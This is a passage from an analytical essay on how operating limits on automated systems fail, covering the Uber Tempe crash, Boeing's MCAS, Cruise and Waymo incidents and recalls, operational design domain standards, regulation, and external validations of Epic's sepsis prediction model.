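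| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then had to predict her path from her current position and the usual behaviour of the new category. Unknown objects had no usual behaviour, so the software treated them as stationary. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. None of these categories led it to predict that she would walk across the road.

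When the software finally recognised an emergency, Uber's limits on braking took effect. The engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software suppressed braking for one second, without sounding an alarm, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. If braking within the cap still could not prevent the collision, the software then sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not permitted it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

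The second in which the system suppressed braking probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. It had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation suggests it would still have hit Herzberg at over 30 miles per hour if it had begun braking at once under these limits.

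The operator was supposed to step in when the software could not act or was not allowed to. She was streaming a video on her phone, looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also noted that people are consistently found in research to be very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which suggests her lapse was not a freak event.

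Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a real car might have avoided her less often. But in a British track test that recreated the crash, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before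 impact. That is weaker evidence, since Uber revised the software after it knew exactly what had happened.

### How MCAS gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It was conventional automation with no machine learning. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. During development, Boeing expanded what MCAS was allowed to do without properly reassessing the danger. A company could do the same with a learned system, and would find it harder to work out what the change might do.

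Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. This caused a much greater movement than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Indonesian investigation quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). AirInsight notes that Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds. Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings reports that because of this lower rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated false activations. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

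MCAS also relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air, although every 737 MAX had two. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says this broke a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirement and long-standing engineering principles.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. A false stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the nose lifted. Less than two minutes after takeoff, the flaps fully retracted and MCAS, an automatic trim system, pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The pilots extended the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from operating. They had no way of knowing this,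 because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

About two and a half minutes later the flaps began to retract again, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of it. As soon as they were fully up, MCAS activated and pushed the nose down for two seconds. The captain countered it for six seconds. MCAS activated again 13 seconds after the first activation, and twice more in the next 40 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

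On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. They reported some malfunctions after landing but did not mention switching off the trim. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed after a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

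The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, but nothing effectively limited the number of activations. If a captain cancelled one, another would soon follow as long as the faulty sensor kept indicating a steep angle. Limiting the size of an action does little if the system can keep repeating it. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, the redesigned MCAS compared both sensors and could activate only once each time they showed a steep angle.

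The FAA was supposed to check changes to MCAS's authority, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the aircraft. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee concluded that the FAA should have kept some of those tasks. Delegation left fewer people with both the duty and the independence to ask whether the old assessment still applied, though it doesn't by itself make an assessment wrong, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best.

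### The Cruise car that pulled over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her as well, and came to a stop. It then moved off to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

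In January 2024, Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, published a technical account. It found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some minor collisions, and this car did so. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because it detected unusual wheel slip and treated this as a fault in the vehicle.

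Driverless cars commonly pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But pulling over is itself an action, and here it relied on the same perception that had just misread the collision. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023 so that they would stay put in more cases, and Waymo has since recalled software after failures of its own. A driverless car that stops after every light knock will sometimes block a fire engine or be hit from behind, but those risks may be acceptable when the car cannot identify what it has hit.

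### Which limits gave way

| Case | Limits that held | What failed | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado | Rules of engagement | Permitted targets: the computer classified an aircraft as a missile | About one minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | Launchers on standby until the order | Condition for firing: preparing to fire and firing took the same order | No reliable figure |
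| Uber | Route, speed and weather | Size of actions and stopping conditions: Uber capped and delayed braking | Two to four seconds for an attentive operator |
| MCAS | Manual flight with flaps up | Size and number of actions: Boeing raised the authority and allowed repetition | Boeing assumed a response within three seconds |
| Cruise | Service area | Stopping condition: the car moved after a collision it had misread | Nobody was in the car |

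None of these systems left the area or conditions in which it was supposed to operate. The accidents therefore complicate the case for geographical boundaries, which don't protect against faults in a system that stays inside them. After fifty thousand trips along the same streets, Uber's software still could not account for people crossing between junctions, because its engineers had not designed it to.

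The limits that failed mostly depended on how the system perceived its surroundings. The Patriot's limit on targets worked only as well as its criteria for identifying missiles, and Cruise's choice between staying still and pulling over depended on recognising the type of collision. This supports the earlier argument that limits are weaker when enforcing them depends on the system's perception. The Air Force's ban on firing without permission did not have this weakness, nor would a strict cap on the number of MCAS activations.

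Uber's braking cap also limited the size of actions, and it would have held whatever the software perceived, but it made the car more dangerous. Designers usually cap an action because the action itself does the harm, as with firing a missile. In a car, braking often prevents harm, so a cap protects against braking for nothing but makes it worse when the car fails to brake for a person. Before limiting an action, designers need to ask which error the limit guards against and what happens if the opposite error occurs.

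People were the last safeguard in three of the four systems, and each organisation seems to have relied on them for more than they could do. The Patriot crews were trained to trust the computer. Boeing expected pilots to diagnose within seconds a function it had not told them about. Uber's operator had the best chance of preventing an accident, because she only needed to watch the road. But Uber could have learned from its in-car videos that operators were using their phones, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

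### Causes without rates

Investigations are good at establishing chains of causes. They can show that the Tornado's power fault and the missing codes on the ground mattered together, which no accident statistic would reveal. They are less reliable about what would have happened under different circumstances. Volvo's simulation and the British inquiry's view of a delayed launch are informed estimates that nobody can check by rerunning the accidents.

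An inquiry's findings also depend on who carries it out. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining how a system was designed, because the officers who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Its best example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display gave altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to work that out themselves. An engineer at RCA, which built the system, had argued in the 1970s for adding a rate-of-change indicator. The 153-page official investigation mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA.

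Companies can also withhold evidence. Cruise's first report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of what Cruise had not disclosed. A driverless taxi has no crew to interview, so investigators depend heavily on logs and videos that the company holds.

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often a limit worked. Uber's exclusion of highways may have prevented several deaths or none. The reports also cannot show how often warnings prove right. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told Hawley that his 1992 paper on the dangers of automated air defence had predicted everything, but nobody keeps a list of warnings about dangers that never materialised.

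Investigations also don't provide error rates, because a rate needs a denominator. Hawley counts two mistaken shootdowns among 11 Patriot engagements, which is 18%. Across the 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board adds that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate smaller still. All of these figures are correct, but a commander deciding whether to trust the next alarm needs the 18% figure, while a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery needs the rate per sortie.

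A good overall record can also mislead. In May 2019, after both MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head pointed out that US airlines had suffered one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights. But hardly any of those flights had tested MCAS with a faulty sensor. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. That record was little evidence that the software could not predict the path of a person crossing the road.

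The Tempe crash allows a rough estimate of the fleet's death rate. If each of the 50,000 trips covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, the fleet drove about 560,000 miles there and killed one person. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one death in 100,000 miles to one in 22 million. This range is probably too pessimistic, because it covers only a route selected because someone died there and omits the miles Uber's cars drove elsewhere.

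## What driverless fleets show about limits on where a car may drive

A fleet's record, unlike a crash investigation, includes the miles driven, so harms can be measured per mile. Waymo's record is the most useful. Its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to company figures reported in TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On city streets they injure people much less often than human drivers do. But they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

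### Writing down where a car may drive

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, also defines the ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. Shakeri's remedy is to write each limit as a statement that is either true or false at a given time and place. A simple ODD might have three of them:

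- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside this ODD as long as all three statements are true.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides a vocabulary for such statements in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environment (weather, light, dust and data connections) and moving objects (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each category has subcategories, and the writer must give measurable limits. If a car can handle only light rain, its ODD should state a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. One limit can also depend on another, so a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain.

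Under the ISO standard, a broad category includes everything beneath it unless the writer excludes something. An ODD that lists motorways therefore includes motorways with roadworks. The writer can exclude these with the term "mobile work zone", which is in the standard's list of zones.

Waymo's ODD in California is about as broad as an ODD can be. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the version that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. Within the mapped area, it covers all types of road, including freeways, and all speed limits, hours, rain and fog. It excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. It has no exception for construction zones, so a Waymo that drove in among road workers would have broken traffic rules without leaving its ODD. Waymo can set tighter limits than the DMV's, for example around certain road features or in certain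 weather, and can change them from day to day.

### Noticing the edge and stopping safely

ISO accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) can list everything a car will meet. The car must therefore keep comparing the conditions around it with the ODD and predict an exit early enough to respond. It can then slow down and continue in a reduced mode, ask a driver to take over if there is one, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. ISO calls this monitoring essential but leaves the requirements for it to others.

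As with the taxi's weather limit, the car can only check the ODD against what it perceives. If its cameras miss a pedestrian on the motorway, the monitor treats the condition "pedestrian present = false" as met and reports no problem.

To reach a minimal risk condition, Waymo's cars use their sensors and detailed maps to look for a place to stop, such as an open stretch of kerb. They use the same method for ordinary drop-offs, so they use it often, though mostly on streets with a kerb. Remote staff can look through the car's cameras and offer information or suggestions, such as a route around an obstruction.

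Staying put can also cause harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles per hour and got out. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 miles per hour, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A rule of staying still after any collision is probably better on average than pulling over, which is what a Cruise taxi was doing when it dragged a woman. In Scottsdale, however, the harmless action would have been to roll forward a little.

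### What regulators require

California splits regulation of driverless cars between two agencies. The DMV approves the vehicles and their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they may drive. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. When the DMV added San Diego, Sacramento and other areas to Waymo's ODD, the company still had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

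California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the DMV's new rules the most significant update since 2018. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), since 1 July a police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company has 72 hours to respond. Companies must report system failures and stuck cars as well as collisions. S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* adds that the rules authorise emergency geofencing (electronically closing an area to the cars) and set mileage thresholds for moving from one permit stage to the next.

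On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties: Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), and UN Regulation No. 185, which sets conditions for approving vehicles. Both require evidence about the company as well as the car. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Adoption alone does not allow driverless cars on any road. A UN regulation takes effect on the date written into it, and only in countries that have not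 opted out. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to take some years to update its own standards.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than average human driving. It also makes a company legally responsible for how the car drives, and limits each authorisation to stated locations and circumstances. Most of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government announced a timetable that allowed for pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

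### Crash rates on city streets

Waymo's main safety claims have grown as its cars have driven more miles. In June 2026 the company said its cars had crashes with serious or fatal injuries at one-thirteenth of the human rate, or about 92% less often. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

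Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, explained the method behind such figures in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and the mileage from Waymo itself. They compared these with police records of human crashes, matched by city, road type and vehicle type. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). For serious injuries of all kinds the reduction was about 85%, but so few had happened that the interval ran from roughly 40% to almost 100%. None of the eleven types of crash they examined was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

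Critics object that the company is assessing its own safety record. This matters less than it might, because the crash reports go to the government and anyone can redo the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff in 2024, also examined liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found about 90% fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven cars. That comparison partly answers a second objection, that the usual benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is appropriate for a city that wants fewer injuries, which should compare the taxis with the drivers it actually has, but the British standard calls for a comparison with careful drivers.

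A third objection is that researchers may overestimate the human crash rate, which would make the taxis look safer by comparison. They adjust the human rate upwards because people don't report every minor crash. But the reductions also appear in crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, which are less likely to be missing from the records.

A low crash rate might also come from luck in who hits whom. Understanding AI reviewed serious Waymo crashes individually and found that in many of them another vehicle had run into the Waymo. In two, nothing touched the Waymo. Fault was mixed or unclear in four, including the one in Scottsdale. This suggests that the cars' driving causes even less harm than the raw crash rate implies, although a car that brakes oddly can provoke a crash that looks like someone else's fault.

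All of this applies only to city streets. Waymo notes in its letter to the Public Utilities Commission that its comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets. The company began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and its published advantage over human drivers does not cover freeway driving.

### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. A fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than American drivers were in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.9 deaths in 170 million miles, so a fleet with none over that distance could have been lucky. Its record would show, at the same confidence, only that its true rate is below about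 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the death rate for human drivers counts every road death, regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one for the taxis. Including it raises the upper limit on the taxis' death rate to about 2.8 per 100 million miles.

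The fleet is growing fast and may soon pass 275 million miles. Even then, many versions of the software will have driven those miles, and the school-bus failures of 2025 show how much one version can differ from the next.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

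Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. It caused no trouble with school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new software, a car waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove on to clear the way. The improvement in prediction had made the older feature dangerous, even when a car correctly identified the school bus.

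Waymo first detected a case of the fault through its monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, then decided on 2 December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update, and by then every car already had it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

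Luck may partly explain why there were no collisions. Government Technology quotes an Austin school district letter describing a recording in which a Waymo passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding people worked normally throughout. That is some reassurance, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can appear from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake.

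The correction may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, a year after Waymo began installing it, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator was asking whether the recall had worked.

### Closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a planned ramp closure into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and returned to freeways. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working, and the company stopped freeway driving again.

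Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days, as expected of cars that share a fault and meet the same signs and cones. A check after the first entry would have prevented most of the others.

According to the filing, cars entered construction zones because the software sometimes failed to recognise them and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software made the cars better at recognising the zones, raised the priority of staying out of them, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

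*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter dates that incident to 5 November. At about the same time, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

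The DMV issued its order on 11 November and made it public six days later. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the repeated entries into zones where people were working, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway service in all five of its 13 operating areas that offered it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

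Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two more recalls on 20 November. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers, which is apparently the whole fleet. The first recall is over closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The second is over cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped, a fault Waymo had already corrected.

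| What the cars did | Reported cause or failure | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on past stopped school buses (autumn 2025) | Gave priority to getting out of the bus's way | New software |
| Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (spring 2026) | Did not treat a detected flood as a reason to stop | Tighter weather limits and new maps, while a remedy was in development |
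| Entered closed freeway lanes (April and May 2026) | Missed the closure or ranked other hazards above it | Pause, new software, better closure data, return |
| Entered closed freeway lanes again (October and November 2026) | No final remedy yet | No driverless freeway service |
| Moved off against police hand signals (2026) | Did not stay stopped | New software |

The flood case comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and NHTSA confirmed the interim limits in a separate letter.

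### How a good average hides a repeated error

These failures are consistent with Waymo's crash statistics. At the start of 2026 the company was providing over a million driverless rides a month, and at that pace eleven entries into closed lanes in 40 days would be fewer than one per 100,000 rides. The autumn entries and the school-bus passes caused no collisions, so crash counts don't include them, and a comparison based on injuries could show a 95% improvement without reflecting them.

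A road worker, like the commander of a Patriot battery, needs to know a different rate, which is how often a Waymo that reaches a closed lane drives into it. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, which the recall filings do not include. The 11 failures could have occurred in 200 encounters or in 20,000. The same problem applies to school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass them illegally, which is the right sort of comparison, but a fair one requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

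The usual cues also tend to mislead in rare situations. Lane markings, maps and the flow of traffic are reliable on almost every mile of freeway, but in a construction closure the markings may lead straight into the work area. A car trained mostly on open lanes is likely to follow them. More miles of ordinary driving improve the car's average performance but do little to prevent this mistake.

### Can a car obey a boundary it cannot see?

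Writing "no construction zones" into the ODD, using ISO's existing term, would have changed little by itself. The cars that failed to recognise a closure would also have failed to recognise that they were leaving their ODD.

The rule is more useful if enforcing it doesn't depend only on the car's own perception. Road authorities know about planned closures, so Waymo can mark them on its maps and route cars around them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the maps include 90% of closures and that the cars recognise 95% of the rest. The cars would enter 0.5% of all closures, or ten a month if the fleet met 2,000. But both safeguards may well fail on the same closures. A crew that closes a lane in a hurry after a crash is unlikely to have told the map-makers and may not have put out many cones. If the cars recognise only half of the unmapped closures, they would enter 100 a month.

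Waymo's June remedy combined maps, perception and remote help in roughly this way, but it failed in the autumn, and the documents do not establish which part failed. They do show that perception was only part of the problem earlier in the year. A car that stops for a school bus and then drives on has detected the bus. The flood fault arose after the car had detected the water, and some of the cars in the May closures had prioritized other hazards. In these cases the software had a reason to stop but gave more weight to another aim. Engineers can correct that without better sensors by making certain stopping conditions absolute, so that aims such as keeping moving or being courteous cannot override them. More cars would then stand still for no good reason, which is tolerable beside a school bus but much less so in a fast lane.

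A ban on freeways is much cruder than a ban on construction zones, but a car needs only its position and a map to obey it. The freeway ban also let California stop the driving with the worst evidence and keep allowing the driving with the best, since Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers exactly the streets where the taxis may still go. A regulator that could only grant or revoke a whole permit might have hesitated longer.

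The ban moves trips from freeways to streets with pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on other roads, so if Waymo's cars were equally good on both, the ban could make some journeys more dangerous. It also shifts risk away from construction crews and possibly onto pedestrians. The DMV's choice looks sensible because Waymo has strong evidence of safety on city streets and a string of failures on freeways, but it depends on a judgement about risks that no one has measured.

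The restriction also came late. Waymo's own pauses in April and May were the same kind of limit, and the company lifted each one after a few weeks. It had changed the software and had reason to expect an improvement, but by 25 June it could not have had much evidence from real closures that the improvement was large enough. Potter reports that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For a rare situation, that proof would have to come largely from staged closures and test drives with a person at the wheel.

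### Tesla's different bargain

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches and remains responsible. Its limits on where it may drive are much looser than Waymo's. Owners can switch it on across most of the road network, and Tesla relies on them to notice when it meets a situation it can't handle. Earlier sections give reasons to doubt that arrangement.

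Federal investigations of Tesla have concentrated on the same two weaknesses that appear in Waymo's recalls. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to know whether the driving system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond properly, which is a question about monitoring an ODD. A year later it opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. Tesla's older Autopilot system followed a pattern similar to the school bus case. The company recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, and within five months NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy had worked.

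Tesla also started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Its record is hard to compare with Waymo's because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions of its crashes confidential, so outsiders can count them but often cannot tell what happened. Figures for Tesla's supervised system are no substitute, because they measure the software and an attentive owner together. When an owner takes over in time to prevent a crash, the statistics show no crash, even though an empty car would have crashed.

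## What studies in hospitals found

Hospital researchers can usually count every patient who developed a disease, including those the software handled correctly, and work out how often it missed one. Waymo's recall filings lack such a denominator. External validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from a different place than where it was developed, is especially useful. Developers tend to test a model on patients much like those it learned from, so their figures seldom show the effects of distribution shift.

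### A sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model may only raise an alert, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, covering 38,455 hospital stays. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it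 was 0.63.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, flagging just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or a patient.

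The first version also performed poorly at some sites other than Michigan. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUCs in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### A better model that still varies

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before switching it on. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Each had adjusted it to its own patients, and the old version ran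 silently alongside for comparison.

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But its performance varied a good deal between sites, and so did the score cutoff at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
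| Sepsis cases excluded because they began before the model could score reliably | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The two sites whose data came only from large referral hospitals had the lowest AUCs. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest this is because patients at these hospitals are more complex and more often develop sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict.

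The last row of the table shows the drawback of a sensible limit. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour, with no blood count available. The limit prevents unreliable alerts, but staff have to find those patients without the model's help.

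False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours.

These results may slightly overstate how well the new version performs. Epic trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the study used to evaluate it, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That definition also counts a patient as infected partly because doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this effect of alerts was probably small. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

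### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

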